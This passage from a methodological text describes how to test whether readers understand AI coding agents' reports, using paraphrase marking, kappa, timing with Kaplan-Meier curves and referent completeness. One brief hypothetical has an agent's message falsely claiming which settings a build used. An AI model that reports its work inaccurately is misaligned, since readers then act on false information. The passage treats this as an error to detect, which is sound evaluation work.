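| **Marker A: not present** | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| **Total** | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The markers agree on 60 + 25 = 85 marks, so pₒ is 0.85. By chance, both would choose "present" 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5% of the time and "not present" 0.30 × 0.35 = 10.5% of the time, so pₑ is 0.56. Kappa is therefore 0.29 / 0.44, or about 0.66.

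On a very easy text, kappa can be low even when the markers rarely disagree. If two markers each find 95 of the 100 statements present but choose different statements as the five missing ones, they still agree on 90. Chance would produce 90.5 agreements on average, so kappa is slightly below zero. Publishing the table of marks along with kappa lets readers see whether a low value comes from frequent disagreement or from an easy text.

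Small disagreements between markers also add up when a paraphrase must contain every required statement to be correct. If two markers agree on 95% of statements, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all four statements for only about 81% of paraphrases. A study should therefore report kappa for the final verdict (correct or not) as well as for the individual statements, and calculate both before the markers discuss their differences.

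Published studies don't always measure agreement between markers. Several people marked the answers in the veterans' hospital study, but Russell and colleagues did not measure their agreement, and recommend kappa for future work. Other studies report the correlation between markers' scores, which can be perfect even if the markers never agree, as when one always gives a point less than the other.

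Researchers can also check whether new markers reach the same conclusions. Arvan and Parde (2025), in *ReproHum*, repeated part of a 2021 experiment in which crowdworkers saw a question and two machine-written paraphrases of it, then chose the one that better preserved the meaning. The experiment covered four systems and 200 questions, with three workers judging each pair.

The new workers ranked the four systems in the same order as the original workers. On a scale from −100 to 100, the best system scored 57, compared with 58 originally, and the worst scored −45, compared with −39. But individual workers often disagreed. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two people, was 0.539, which a common scale labels "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60).

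Averages over hundreds of judgements can be stable even when single judgements are not. This helps when comparing models, but less when deciding whether a particular reader understood. The crowdworkers also only had to pick the better of two paraphrases, whereas a marker with an answer key has to decide whether one paraphrase is good enough. A study should publish its key and marking instructions so that others can check the marking. Arvan and Parde cite a review of 177 papers with human evaluations, in which only about 13% gave enough accessible information for others to repeat the work with confidence.

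### Copying, guessing, poor writing and ambiguity

A reader who copies words from the text may still understand them. An engineer may write "old baseline" because everyone on the project uses that term, and know exactly which settings it means. The marker can't tell this engineer from a stranger who copied the phrase without understanding it. An interviewer can find out by asking every reader the same neutral follow-up, such as "How would you explain that to someone outside the project?" Asking only the readers whose answers look weak would give them an extra chance that other readers don't get.

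Judging a paraphrase by its closeness to the original makes the problem worse. In the experiment that Arvan and Parde repeated, the system that best preserved the meaning also changed the questions least. That was a reasonable result for software that rewrites questions, but a reader judged by the same standard could do well by changing almost nothing.

How the tester asks for a paraphrase also matters. *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* covers seven studies of teach-back and reports better comprehension but lower patient satisfaction. In one study, patients found teach-back "condescending". A tester can reduce the risk of seeming condescending by explaining that the text is being tested, not the reader.

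Guessing causes the opposite error, because the reader gets credit for something the text didn't teach them. Kintsch and van Dijk counted every statement that matched the text as a reproduction, but acknowledge that some were probably reconstructions that happened to be right. Their figures for reproductions are therefore upper limits. After three months, reproductions had fallen from 72% to 48% of what students wrote, and the share of reconstructions had almost doubled as students filled gaps in their memory with plausible material. Errors still made up only 1%.

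In the agent's message, statement 4 is the easiest to guess, since warnings about deadlines usually include something that will go wrong if the reader misses them. As a precaution, the tester can ask a separate group who haven't seen the message to guess the contents of a coding agent's warning about a failed upload and a Friday deadline. If many of them produce statement 4, including it in a paraphrase is weak evidence that a reader understood the text. Unexpected details, such as the check that hid the failure, are better evidence because they are harder to guess.

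Some readers understand a text but write badly. Paraphrase testing and teach-back largely avoid this problem because people answer aloud. For written answers, the marker should ignore spelling, grammar and style. Kim (2025), in *Feasibility of NLP Metrics in Automatic Paraphrase Evaluation for EFL Learners*, used a rubric that scored meaning separately from mechanical errors, changes of vocabulary and changes of sentence structure. All four matter in a test of English writing, but only meaning should count in a test of comprehension. A reader who repeats "last month's settings" for lack of a better phrase should not lose marks.

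A text may also have no single intended meaning. A government team wanted to ask on a form when people had last been "gainfully employed". *Paraphrase testing* reports that readers understood this in at least three ways: any job, a job with benefits or the chance to save, and a job that kept them above the poverty level. Government agencies may also define "gainful" differently from one another. If the writer would accept more than one reading, the answer key should list all of them before the test. If the writer needs one particular reading, as on a form, the other answers are wrong and the wording needs to change. This kind of test doesn't suit poems or deliberately vague statements.

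### When the author is a model

Russell and colleagues consulted the clinicians about what they meant, but nobody can consult a model's intention in the same way. A tester can ask the model what it meant, but the reply is also machine-generated text, which may vary between requests and may be wrong about what happened. The reply can serve as a draft answer key if someone checks it against other evidence.

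For a coding agent, that evidence is the record of the session, including logs that show whether the second upload failed and which settings the build used. Someone who knows the project can write an answer key from it, and a second person can independently write another. If the keys differ on what the reader needs to know, the two writers should resolve the difference before testing anyone.

Checking a message against the logs may also show that the message is false. Suppose it says that tonight's build uses last month's settings, but the logs show that the build used this month's. A reader who paraphrases the message accurately has understood it but now believes something untrue. The marker should give credit for comprehension, and the study should report the false claim as the model's error. The marking key therefore needs to list both what the message claims and what actually happened.

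In an experiment, the tester can avoid most of these problems by writing the answer key, a list of factual statements, before the model writes the text. The tester then gives the model material that contains those statements and asks it to write a report for a stranger. Before any reader sees the report, someone checks which statements it includes, so that the tester can distinguish statements the model left out from those it explained badly.

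### Marking by machine

Having two people mark every statement by hand takes a long time, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Kim tested three automatic measures on 1,000 paraphrases by 100 Korean students of English. One was cosine similarity, which turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Its correlation with human scores for meaning ranged from 0.44 to 0.67 over five tasks, while the two human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.86 on average. A measure of changed vocabulary matched human scores for vocabulary change more closely, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.77, which suggests that a simple program can detect new words more easily than preserved meaning.

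Language models can correctly judge some sentence pairs that similarity-based measures get wrong. *-PLUIE* (Lemesle, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested both on pairs of French sentences in which words had been replaced either with synonyms or with words that look similar but mean something else. The sentences in each pair therefore shared most of their words, even when their meanings differed. The similarity-based measures accepted every pair as a paraphrase and were right only 33% of the time. Two language models, Phi-4 and Llama 3, were right between 67% and 75% of the time, depending on the model and how the researchers posed the question.

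Those figures are less impressive than they look, because only 33.6% of the pairs were true paraphrases and a program that rejected every pair would have been right about 66% of the time. When Phi-4 simply answered yes or no, it was right on 74% of the pairs, but it recognised only half of the true paraphrases, and about a third of the pairs it accepted were false. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better, but a high score on such a test means little unless it is compared with the score from always giving the same answer.

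Both studies compared a sentence with its source instead of marking readers' paraphrases against a key of facts. For the agent's message, that comparison would favour the reader who wrote "the gate ate the second retry". It would be better to give the machine the paraphrase and one statement from the key, without the original message, and ask whether the paraphrase contains, omits or contradicts the statement. This task is narrower than judging clarity, because the machine doesn't have to predict what a person would find hard.

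A language model used as a marker needs the same check as a human marker. Two people mark a sample of the paraphrases, and the tester calculates kappa between the two people and between the model and each person. The sample should include many copied and vague answers, because a model that has learned common software jargon might mark a phrase like "flip the flag" as correct even when the reader didn't understand it.

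## How is the time to a correct paraphrase measured?

Measuring the time to a correct paraphrase requires a clock, a time limit and a rule for handling readers who never succeed. The choice of rule can change which of two texts appears clearer.

Time matters because people can understand two texts equally well and still work much harder on one of them. An engineer who reads 20 agent messages every morning would spend about 17 minutes on them at 50 seconds each, but 50 minutes at 150 seconds each. If the engineer paraphrased every message correctly in both cases, a count of correct paraphrases would give both sets of messages the same score.

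Wylie Communications' *Story structure affects readability scores* (2021), a trade article for writers, describes a 1977 experiment by Kintsch, Mandel and Kozminsky. Half of the participants read 1,400-word stories, and the other half read the same stories with the content scrambled. Both groups wrote very similar summaries, but the scrambled stories took much longer to read.

### Earlier uses of time as a score

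In 1973, Walter Kintsch and Janice Keenan timed people reading sentences of about the same length that contained different numbers of propositions. Readers took about 1.5 seconds longer for each additional proposition they later recalled. *Propositional density*, a 2024 review by Harrag, Sabil and colleagues, compares two 16-word sentences about a farmer, one with six propositions and another with nine that mentions drought, planting, a search for help and prayers for rain. The review reports that when the word count stays the same, people read denser text more slowly and recall less of it.

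Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *Keep it Simple*, came closer to timing correct understanding. They had trained a program called KiS, based on the early language model GPT-2, to simplify news articles. Crowdworkers read passages of about 200 words and answered five multiple-choice questions on each. After submitting, they learned which answers were wrong and had to resubmit until all five were right. There was no time limit. The passages were original articles, versions that educators at Newsela had simplified for schools, or the output of one of three programs.

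| Version, fastest first | Length compared with original | Average time (seconds) | Speed adjusted for length | Average submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KiS | 0.87 | 142.6 | 1.06 | 4.10 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.97 | 161.0 | 1.04 | 4.70 |
| Newsela | 1.08 | 163.3 | 1.15 | 5.10 |
| Original | 1.00 | 174.0 | 1.00 | 4.23 |
| ACCESS | 0.96 | 188.5 | 0.88 | 6.69 |

Readers of the KiS versions finished 18% sooner than readers of the originals, a statistically significant difference. Much of the difference came from one of the four articles, about an iceberg, where the average fell from 208 to 119 seconds. Without that article, the averages would be about 161 seconds for the originals and 150 for the KiS versions. For another article, about library camps, the paper gives averages of 160 seconds (original) and 136 (KiS) in one place but 167 and 171 in another, so it is unclear whether simplification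 saved any time there.

The design prevented readers from getting a fast time by submitting wrong answers and moving on, but they could still reach the right answers by elimination. One question asked whether any camps had been cancelled and offered only "Yes" and "No", so a reader who got it wrong once knew the answer without rereading the text. Readers averaged more than four submissions for every version, which suggests that they spent much of the measured time correcting answers. The researchers removed cases with ten or more resubmissions because those workers seemed to be trying combinations at random, though some of them may have found the text baffling.

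*Time Is Effort* (Vadehra, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) timed editors to measure how much work grammar-correction programs save. Eight professional editors made 17,367 timed corrections. They spent an average of 31.16 seconds on a raw sentence, 26.82 seconds on one that a program called GECToR had corrected first, and 27.46 seconds on one that another program, GEC-PD, had corrected. A different editor handled each of the three versions of a sentence, so nobody saved time by remembering it.

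Vadehra and colleagues distinguish the time an editor takes from the number of changes and from the mental effort of finding and fixing the errors. A sentence may need only one new comma but take a while to understand, and a count of changes would not reflect that time. The team also trained a program to predict editing time from the number and type of changes. Its predictions were off by 16 to 19 seconds on average, which is a large error when a typical correction takes about half a minute.

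Unlike time to correct paraphrase, these times run only until the editor is satisfied, whether or not the correction is right.

### Running the clock

The tester explains the task and the reader's purpose before showing the text, so the measured time doesn't include reading the instructions. The clock starts when the text appears and stops when the reader submits a paraphrase that markers later judge correct.

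A tester could stop the clock when readers press a button to show they are ready to write. But if the text stays on the screen, readers can press the button early and keep reading as they type. Hiding the text prevents this but makes the exercise partly a memory test. Stopping the clock when readers submit their paraphrase is simpler, but the total then includes typing time.

To remove the typing time, the tester can first time each reader copying a short, familiar passage. Suppose a reader copies 5 characters per second and later submits a 200-character paraphrase after 140 seconds. Typing accounts for about 40 seconds, which leaves about 100 seconds. This is an estimate, because people also think while they type, and the subtraction removes some of that thinking time. A study should therefore publish the raw times as well. A comparison between two texts is unreliable if the subtraction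 changes its result.

Retries are harder to handle. With only one attempt, a reader who submits a wrong paraphrase after 90 seconds fails, even if another minute would have been enough. Allowing another attempt solves that problem, but then someone must pause the clock and mark each answer on the spot. Feedback also gives hints. If a reader of the agent's message writes "turn off strict_uploads" and the tester replies that the direction is wrong, the reader can work out that the answer is "turn on" without the text. Even from "not yet", the reader learns that something needs to change.

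One compromise is to let readers revise as often as they like, without feedback, while the software saves every version. If the final version is correct, markers look back through the saved versions for the point from which the paraphrase stayed correct. This rewards readers who check their own work.

The tester also needs a time limit, since some readers would otherwise keep trying indefinitely. A small pilot can show when successes become rare. The tester should set the limit and the rules on retries before seeing any results, and use the same ones for every text in the comparison.

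### Ten readers, two texts

In this invented example, ten people read text A and ten others read text B. Each has 300 seconds, and the times exclude typing.

- **Text A:** eight readers succeed, at 60, 75, 80, 95, 110, 130, 160 and 210 seconds. Two never succeed.
- **Text B:** four readers succeed, at 40, 45, 50 and 55 seconds. Six never succeed.

Most people would say that A is the clearer text, but several common ways of summarising the times put B ahead.

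| Summary | Text A | Text B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 40% | A |
| Average time of successful readers | 115 s | 47.5 s | B |
| Inverse efficiency score | 143.8 s | 118.8 s | B |
| Average with failures counted as 300 s | 152 s | 199 s | A |
| Total time per correct paraphrase | 190 s | 497.5 s | A |

The average over successful readers leaves out six of the ten people who read text B. If B were so obscure that only one insider succeeded, and did so in 20 seconds, its average would look even better.

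The inverse efficiency score tries to correct for this by dividing the average successful time by the success rate:

- Text A: 115 / 0.8 = 143.8 seconds
- Text B: 47.5 / 0.4 = 118.8 seconds

B still comes out ahead because the formula penalizes failure too little. It gives the time needed per success if a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one. That assumption is reasonable when people press a key within about a second, whether they are right or wrong, but it is poor here because B's successful readers averaged 47.5 seconds and the others spent up to 300 seconds without succeeding.

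Counting each failure as 300 seconds gives totals of 1,520 seconds for A and 1,990 for B, or averages of 152 and 199. Dividing the totals by the number of correct paraphrases gives 190 seconds per correct paraphrase for A and 497.5 for B. This measure is useful to an employer because it is the staff time each correct reading takes.

Both calculations depend heavily on the limit. If the tester had stopped everyone at 120 seconds, five readers of A and four of B would have succeeded. Counting the failures as 120 seconds would give averages of 102 seconds for A and 91 for B, so B would again look faster. With a limit of 600 seconds and no further successes, the averages would be 212 for A and 379 for B. A study that reports such an average must state its limit, and averages from studies with different limits are not comparable.

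### Censored times and the Kaplan-Meier curve

For a reader who fails, the recorded 300 seconds is a censored time. The true time might be 310 seconds or an hour, or the reader might never succeed. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They often use a Kaplan-Meier curve, which works for readers too.

The curve shows the estimated share of readers who have not yet succeeded at each moment. It starts at 1 and drops at each success. To find its height at time t, the tester multiplies together one factor for every success time up to t:

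S(t) = product of (1 − d / n)

Here d is the number of readers who succeed at that time, and n is the number still trying just before it. For text A, ten readers are trying when the first succeeds at 60 seconds, so the curve falls to 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Nine are still trying when the next reader succeeds at 75 seconds, so the curve falls to 0.9 × (1 − 1/9) = 0.8.

| Time | Text A: not yet correct | Text B: not yet correct |
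|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 100% | 70% |
| 60 seconds | 90% | 60% |
| 100 seconds | 60% | 60% |
| 150 seconds | 40% | 60% |
| 300 seconds | 20% | 60% |

The Kaplan-Meier median is the earliest time at which the curve reaches one half or lower. For A it is 110 seconds, when the fifth of the ten readers succeeds. For B the curve never falls below 0.6, so the study should report the median as "not reached" rather than invent a number for readers whose times nobody observed. The median is also less sensitive to the time limit than the average. A's median would be 110 seconds with a limit of 120, 300 or 600 seconds.

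The whole curve shows more than the median does. B's readers are ahead for the first minute and a half, so someone who can spend only 60 seconds on a message is better off with B. But B's curve is flat after 55 seconds. You would expect this pattern from a message like "The gate swallowed the second retry", which a few insiders understand at once and strangers can't work out however long they look at it. A flat curve suggests that giving readers more time won't help, though it doesn't prove that information is missing.

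When everyone either succeeds or runs out of time, the formula gives the same result as counting the people who have not succeeded. It is more useful when someone leaves early for an unrelated reason, because the tester can use the time before they left without guessing what would have happened afterwards. Suppose one of A's two unsuccessful readers loses their internet connection after 100 seconds. By then four people have succeeded and the curve is at 0.6. Only five are still trying when the next one succeeds at 110 seconds, so the curve falls to 0.6 × (1 − 1/5) = 0.48.

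This works only if the people who leave would have done about as well as those who stay. Readers who give up because the text makes no sense don't meet that condition. Suppose B's six unsuccessful readers all quit after 30 seconds and the tester treats them like the reader with the lost connection. Only four people remain when the first success comes at 40 seconds, so the curve falls to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The median is now 45 seconds, and the curve implies that everyone would have understood the text within a minute. The tester should instead record people who give up, or whose final paraphrase is wrong, as not having succeeded by 300 seconds.

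Even a careful curve is easier to interpret next to the success rate. A fair summary for text A is "eight of ten succeeded, with a median of 110 seconds", and for text B, "four of ten succeeded, all within 55 seconds, and the median was not reached". The times alone make B look quick, and the success rate alone doesn't show how long readers took. A's rate would still be 80% if its eight successful readers had each needed 290 seconds.

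### Fast and slow readers

People differ a great deal in how fast they read. In *Examining the time course of post collaborative benefits across word lists*, a memory experiment, participants spent as long as they needed on two short passages. They averaged 107.81 seconds on one and 110.89 on the other, with standard deviations (how far individual times typically lie from the average) of 74.66 and 47.60. With variation that large and only ten readers per text, the measured times for two equally clear texts could differ considerably just because different people read them.

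Random assignment prevents a systematic advantage for either text, but the readers of each text can still differ by chance. A tester can reduce the effect of those differences by having each person read several texts about different events, in varying order, with some from each model being compared. The analysis can then estimate how much of each time is due to the person. *Reading Times across Sentences, Texts, and Persons* similarly separates the effects of sentence, text and reader features, using 10,701 sentence reading times from 123 college students who each read four texts.

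Another option is to time each reader on the same plain passage first, then divide their time on the test message by their time on that passage. A reader who takes 60 seconds on the passage and 120 on the message has a ratio of 2, and so does a reader who takes 30 and 60. The ratio adjusts for general reading speed but not for knowledge of the subject. If the message is about a build system, an engineer who knows that system may read the plain passage slowly and still understand the message in seconds.

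### Long and short texts

Dividing the time by the number of words adjusts for longer texts taking longer to read, but it can favor padded texts. If readers need 150 seconds to paraphrase a 25-word message, they take 6 seconds per word. If a 75-word version also takes them 150 seconds, the figure drops to 2 seconds per word.

Laban and colleagues adjusted for length differently. They estimated how long readers would have needed for an original article of the same length as each simplified version, then divided that estimate by the actual time. The Newsela versions, which were 8% longer than the originals, had the highest ratio, 1.15, and KiS fell to 1.06. The researchers concluded that good simplification can involve making a text longer.

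The published figures match the assumption that an 8% longer text should take 8% more time. But the correlation between length and completion time in the same study was only 0.09, and answering five questions takes a while however short the passage is. The adjustment may therefore have overcorrected in favor of the longer versions. The unadjusted times are more practical because they measure how soon a person can get the information.

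If two texts have the same answer key, total time is the fairest comparison. A longer version's extra words add reading time, but they may save more time than they add if they explain something. When the keys differ in size, dividing the time by the number of required statements makes more sense than dividing it by the number of words, and is closer to what Kintsch and Keenan did. Even then, the statements need to be of similar difficulty, since a date is easier to restate than a chain of causes.

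### When slower reading is better

Readers can usually go faster if they accept more mistakes. Instructions to "answer as quickly as possible" will produce shorter times and more wrong paraphrases than instructions to "make sure you are right", so every group in a study needs the same wording. A flat fee per text also encourages people to rush, unless they cannot finish until their answers are correct, as in the study by Laban and colleagues.

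Even with identical instructions, people may change their pace to suit the task. In *A fan effect in anaphor processing*, participants read a sentence listing either two or five nouns, then a sentence that referred back to one of them, and then responded to a test word. With five nouns, they responded more slowly and less accurately, but they read the second sentence faster. Most of the speed-up came before the word that referred back, in a stretch that was identical in both versions. The researchers suspect that people hurried to reach the test before they forgot the list. Reading times for the second sentence alone would therefore have made the harder version look easier.

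Slowing down can also be a sensible response to difficult material. Harrag and colleagues describe an experiment in which older adults spent more time than younger ones on dense sentences. The experimenters suggested that the older readers were compensating for a smaller working memory by breaking the sentences into manageable pieces. The older readers still remembered less, but they would probably have remembered even less if rushed. Experts may take longer too, as they did in the 1990 study by Kintsch and colleagues.

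Differences in speed are only worth comparing between texts that readers paraphrase correctly about equally often, because a slower reader may be taking more care. With the agent's message, one reader might stop to ask which way to flip the flag and turn on the right setting after two minutes, while a quicker reader wrongly turns it off after 40 seconds. A rewrite that raises the success rate from 40% to 80% can be an improvement even if the successful readers take twice as long.

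## How can one test whether readers know what each expression refers to?

A tester can ask readers what each referring expression in a text stands for, one at a time. When a newcomer fails to paraphrase the agent's message about the gate, the marker learns which statements are missing from the paraphrase, but not always which words caused the failure. Asking separately what "the gate" and "the flag" refer to can identify those words.

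### How readers find a referent

A reader who meets the word "she" has to search memory for a suitable woman or girl. Often the text mentioned her in the last sentence or two, but sometimes the search takes more inference. *In search of referents for nouns and pronouns* (Clark and Sengul, 1979) notes that the same is true of descriptions such as "the woman".

Clark and Haviland's *Comprehension and the Given-New Contract* (1977) breaks the search into steps, using the sentence "It was Percival who piqued the professor". The reader first separates what the sentence takes for granted (someone piqued the professor) from what it adds (it was Percival). The reader then searches memory for an *antecedent*, something already known that matches the part taken for granted, and attaches the new information to it. This works only if the reader has exactly one matching antecedent and it is the one the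 writer had in mind.

Readers who find no match in memory for an expression can sometimes infer one, which Clark and Haviland call *bridging*. When bridging fails, readers can create a new entry in memory, which is called *addition*. For example, if a story opens with "The old woman died", readers assume that there was an old woman.

Addition helps explain why a stranger can read the agent's message without stopping, because the stranger assumes that there is some gate. A novelist can go on to describe the old woman, but the agent's message contains nothing more about the gate.

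A reader who doesn't know the project can look up a name like strict_uploads in its settings, but "the flag" could refer to any on/off setting.

### What an inference costs

Haviland and Clark timed bridging in experiments published in 1974. Sixteen people read pairs of sentences and pressed a button as soon as they felt they understood each sentence. Half the pairs stated the antecedent directly, as in "Horace got some beer out of the car. The beer was warm." In the other half, readers had to infer it: "Horace got some picnic supplies out of the car. The beer was warm."

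The result might have come only from repeating the word "beer". In a second experiment, the indirect version therefore began "Horace was especially fond of beer", which includes the word but doesn't mean that any beer was there. A third experiment, with 27 people, tested words such as "again". The sentence "This Christmas he got drunk again" followed either a sentence about Larry getting drunk last Christmas or one about him going to a lot of parties.

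| Experiment | Antecedent stated | Antecedent inferred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer or picnic supplies | 835 ms | 1,016 ms | 181 ms |
| "Beer" in both versions | 1,031 ms | 1,168 ms | 137 ms |
| "Too", "either", "again", "still" | 1,323 ms | 1,397 ms | 74 ms |

*Average time spent on the second sentence, in milliseconds.*

The second experiment is the most relevant to machine-generated text because it shows that repeating a word is not enough to tell readers what it refers to. If an agent writes "the gate" in five messages, a stranger who reads all five may still not know what the gate is.

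These delays are short, but every pair gave readers something to infer from, which someone who hasn't seen the agent's session lacks. The button presses also recorded only when people felt they had understood. A reader who quickly settled on the wrong referent would still have pressed the button quickly, so a tester has to ask readers what the expression refers to in order to find out whether they got it right.

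### Labels that only the participants share

People who talk repeatedly about the same object tend to settle on the same words for it, which psychologists call *lexical entrainment*. In a 1996 study, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark found only a 10% chance that people in one conversation would choose the same term for a common object as people in another. As partners keep referring to the same things, their labels become shorter and more private.

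Brennan and Clark explained the habit as a *conceptual pact*, a temporary agreement to view an object in a certain way. The later study *When conceptual pacts are broken* compares this with a simpler possible explanation, that people just associate the object with the words they used last time. Under either explanation, outsiders are at a disadvantage because they were not there to make the agreement or form the association.

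A coding agent may coin labels that no reader knows. The agent can work for hours while nobody is reading, so even the person who started the session may never have seen a label, let alone accepted it. *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* reports that its author had to ask what several coined labels meant, despite having the session to refer to. A tester therefore shouldn't assume that the user who started the session is an insider who knows the labels.

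Clark and Haviland describe a text that only insiders can follow. John and Bill come into a room, and then "he" dashes to a plate and eats the dog food on it. The story makes sense to someone who knows that Bill is John's dog. Clark and Haviland argue that in a conversation, it matters little whether outsiders can work this out. That is reasonable, but colleagues who took no part in an agent's session may have to act on its report. Researchers therefore have to decide which readers a text is for before they can call an expression in it unclear.

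### Referential clarity in summarisation

The nearest earlier measure is a question from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluated programs that summarise news. An early version, in *An Introduction to DUC-2004* (2004), asked assessors how much trouble they had identifying what noun phrases referred to.

The next year's question was about "referential clarity", with five possible answers from "very poor" to "very good". Dang (2005), in *Overview of DUC 2005*, explains that the question covered both who or what each expression referred to and what role that person or thing had in the story. A summary that gave someone's full name could therefore still lose marks for not explaining who they were.

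In 2005, all ten human summarisers scored significantly higher on referential clarity than 30 of the 32 automatic systems. The two exceptions each took their text from a single article. NIST's baseline copied the first 250 words of the most recent article, and the other system picked sentences and kept them in order. Most of the other programs collected sentences from 25 to 50 articles, so a sentence containing "he" could appear in a summary without the sentence that named him. Some programs tried to work out who the pronoun referred to or added the preceding sentence, and some left out every sentence with a pronoun.

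*Overview of DUC 2006* (Dang, 2006) gives average scores for the following year. The baseline again copied from one article and scored 4.70 for referential clarity, while the 34 competing systems scored between 1.90 and 4.00. But the baseline came 34th out of 35 for how well its content answered the question, with 2.04, so a summary with clear references can still leave out most of what the reader asked for.

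These scores are a weak guide to what newcomers would understand. The assessor who rated the summaries on a topic had written a summary of the same articles, and had usually chosen the articles too, so they might recognise "the senator" when a newcomer would not. Assessors also didn't have to say who the senator was, so one who had the wrong person in mind could still rate the summary's references as clear. Each summary got a single rating for referential clarity, so the score didn't show which expressions had caused problems.

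### Calculating referent completeness

Referent completeness replaces the rating with a count of correct identifications:

referent completeness = referring expressions identified correctly / all referring expressions in the text

With several readers, the tester averages their scores. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the referring expressions in the text.
2. Fix the referent of each one, using the record of the session.
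3. Ask unaided readers what each expression refers to.
4. Mark each answer right, wrong or "don't know".

The list of expressions to test should include only those that refer to a particular thing. "The second retry" belongs on the list, but "retries" in "Retries are slow" doesn't, because that sentence is about retries in general. If the text uses several wordings for the same thing, the list should include all of them. Two people should make the list separately and settle any differences before the test.

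Testers should also decide in advance how exact an answer must be. If the reader needs to know that "the nightly run" means tonight's build, "some kind of build" is too vague an answer.

The questions must not give away the answers. "What does 'the flag' refer to here?" is better than "Which setting is the flag?", which reveals that the flag is a setting. Readers should keep the text in front of them and know that "don't know" is an acceptable answer. If they also have to paraphrase the text, they should do that first, because the questions draw attention to words they may have skimmed over. Multiple-choice questions are quicker to mark, but someone who guesses among four options has a one-in-four chance of being right.

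The agent's message has seven referring expressions. Here are the answers of an invented newcomer who knows something about software but nothing about the project:

| Expression | Referent | Newcomer's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| the gate | the automatic check on uploads | "Don't know." | don't know |
| the second retry | the second upload attempt | "The third attempt at something." | wrong |
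| the nightly run | tonight's automatic build | "The automatic build tonight." | right |
| the old baseline | last month's settings | "The previous version of the program." | wrong |
| the flag | the strict_uploads setting | "Don't know." | don't know |
| Friday | Friday 9 October | "This Friday, the 9th." | right |
| the fix | the repair to the upload program | "Don't know." | don't know |

The newcomer identifies two of the seven, for a score of 2/7, or 0.29. The answer about the second retry is reasonable, since a second retry would normally be the third attempt, but it is wrong because the session record shows that the agent meant the second attempt. The wording caused this mistake, though the score doesn't show whether a mistake comes from the text or the reader.

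A rewrite can name each thing more fully:

> The automatic upload check hid that the second upload attempt had failed, so tonight's automatic build will use last month's settings. The upload repair won't reach users unless you switch on the strict_uploads setting before Friday 9 October.

If the newcomer now identifies all seven things, the score is 7/7, or 1. The rewrite has 37 words, 12 more than the original. The part about the build, originally "so the nightly run ships on the old baseline", still has nine words. Most of the extra words are there to identify the check, the setting, the date and the repair, or to state plainly that the upload failed.

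A reader of the rewrite can answer a question by copying "the strict_uploads setting" without knowing what it is. If the reader has to find the thing an expression refers to, the tester can show the project's list of settings and ask the reader to point to the right one. For other expressions, the tester can ask the reader to describe the thing in different words.

Readers can also misunderstand the rewrite if they don't know when the agent wrote it. Someone who opens the message in December may take "last month's settings" to mean November's, even if the agent wrote it in an earlier month. A test should therefore show readers the date of any message that uses words like "last month" or "tonight".

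Adding easy references can raise the score without explaining anything. If the agent's original message had also mentioned "you", "this project" and "today", and the newcomer had understood all three, the score would have risen from 2/7 to 5/10, but the newcomer would have known no more about the gate or the flag. To compare two versions of the message fairly, the tester can score the same seven things in both and report any new expressions separately.

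### Expressions that readers need in order to act

An overall score gives every expression equal weight, but readers need some more than others. To carry out the agent's instruction, the reader needs to identify the flag and Friday. A reader who identifies everything except the flag scores 6/7 (0.86) but can't follow the instruction, while one who identifies only the flag and Friday scores 2/7 (0.29) but knows which setting to change and by when.

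Before the test, the tester should choose the expressions readers must understand in order to act, and then score each one separately. If readers need all of them, the most useful figure is the share of readers who identified every one. Suppose that 14 of 20 readers identify what "the flag" refers to and 15 identify what "Friday" refers to. The average success rate is 72.5%, but anywhere from 9 to 14 readers could have identified both.

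A reader could get a perfect score and still misunderstand the message. For example, they could identify all seven things but misread "flip" and switch strict_uploads off. This test would miss the mistake because "flip" is a verb and so isn't on the list of referring expressions, but the paraphrase test would catch it.

### Why wrong answers need their own count

Referent completeness gives no credit for either a wrong answer or "don't know". But a confident wrong answer is worse because the reader is less likely to ask for clarification. A contradiction in a paraphrase is worse than an omission for the same reason.

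A small change in wording can raise the score and cause more harm. Suppose ten readers see "the flag" and all answer "don't know". Ten others see "the upload flag", and five correctly choose strict_uploads while five confidently choose a different setting, allow_uploads. The score for this expression rises from 0 to 0.5, but five people would now change the wrong setting.

A tester could subtract points for wrong answers, but the right penalty depends on how much damage a mistake would do. It is simpler to publish the number of right, wrong and "don't know" answers alongside the score. The newcomer in the table gave two right answers, two wrong answers and three "don't know" answers.

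Readers may also be slow to question what a sentence takes for granted. Clark and Haviland describe a 1974 experiment in which Hornby read people a sentence, showed them a picture for a twentieth of a second and asked whether the sentence was true. One picture showed a girl petting a cat. People missed the error 39% of the time when it was in the new information ("It is the boy who is petting the cat") and 72% of the time when it was in what the sentence took for granted ("It is the girl who is petting the dog").

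Clark and Haviland explain that people check the new part and trust the rest. Similarly, a writer who says "the old baseline" assumes the reader knows which baseline it is. But someone reading a message can go back and check, which Hornby's participants couldn't do with a picture that had disappeared. The experiment suggests why readers might not notice a wrong referent, but it doesn't show how often this happens with written messages.

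### Checking the text without readers

An auditor can also look for unclear references in the text itself. *LQVSumm* (Friedrich, Valeeva and Palmer) describes about 2,000 automatic summaries in which annotators marked faults such as pronouns without antecedents. The paper reports good agreement between annotators for such an open-ended task.

This kind of audit needs no test readers and identifies the exact words that need attention, but it can't show what readers already know. An audit of the agent's message would show that it introduces none of the seven things it refers to. The newcomer still identifies two of them, and an engineer on the project might identify all seven. Many expressions, such as "the Moon", don't need an introduction. Evaluators should therefore report audit results separately from referent completeness.

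Coreference software automates part of the audit by grouping the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing. *Automatic Evaluation of Linguistic Quality in Multi-Document Summarization* used this information to predict NIST's ratings. The best predictors of referential clarity measured how well neighbouring parts of a summary fitted together, partly by using coreference. But the ratings came from assessors who already knew the articles, so even a program that predicted them perfectly would only reproduce those assessors' judgements.

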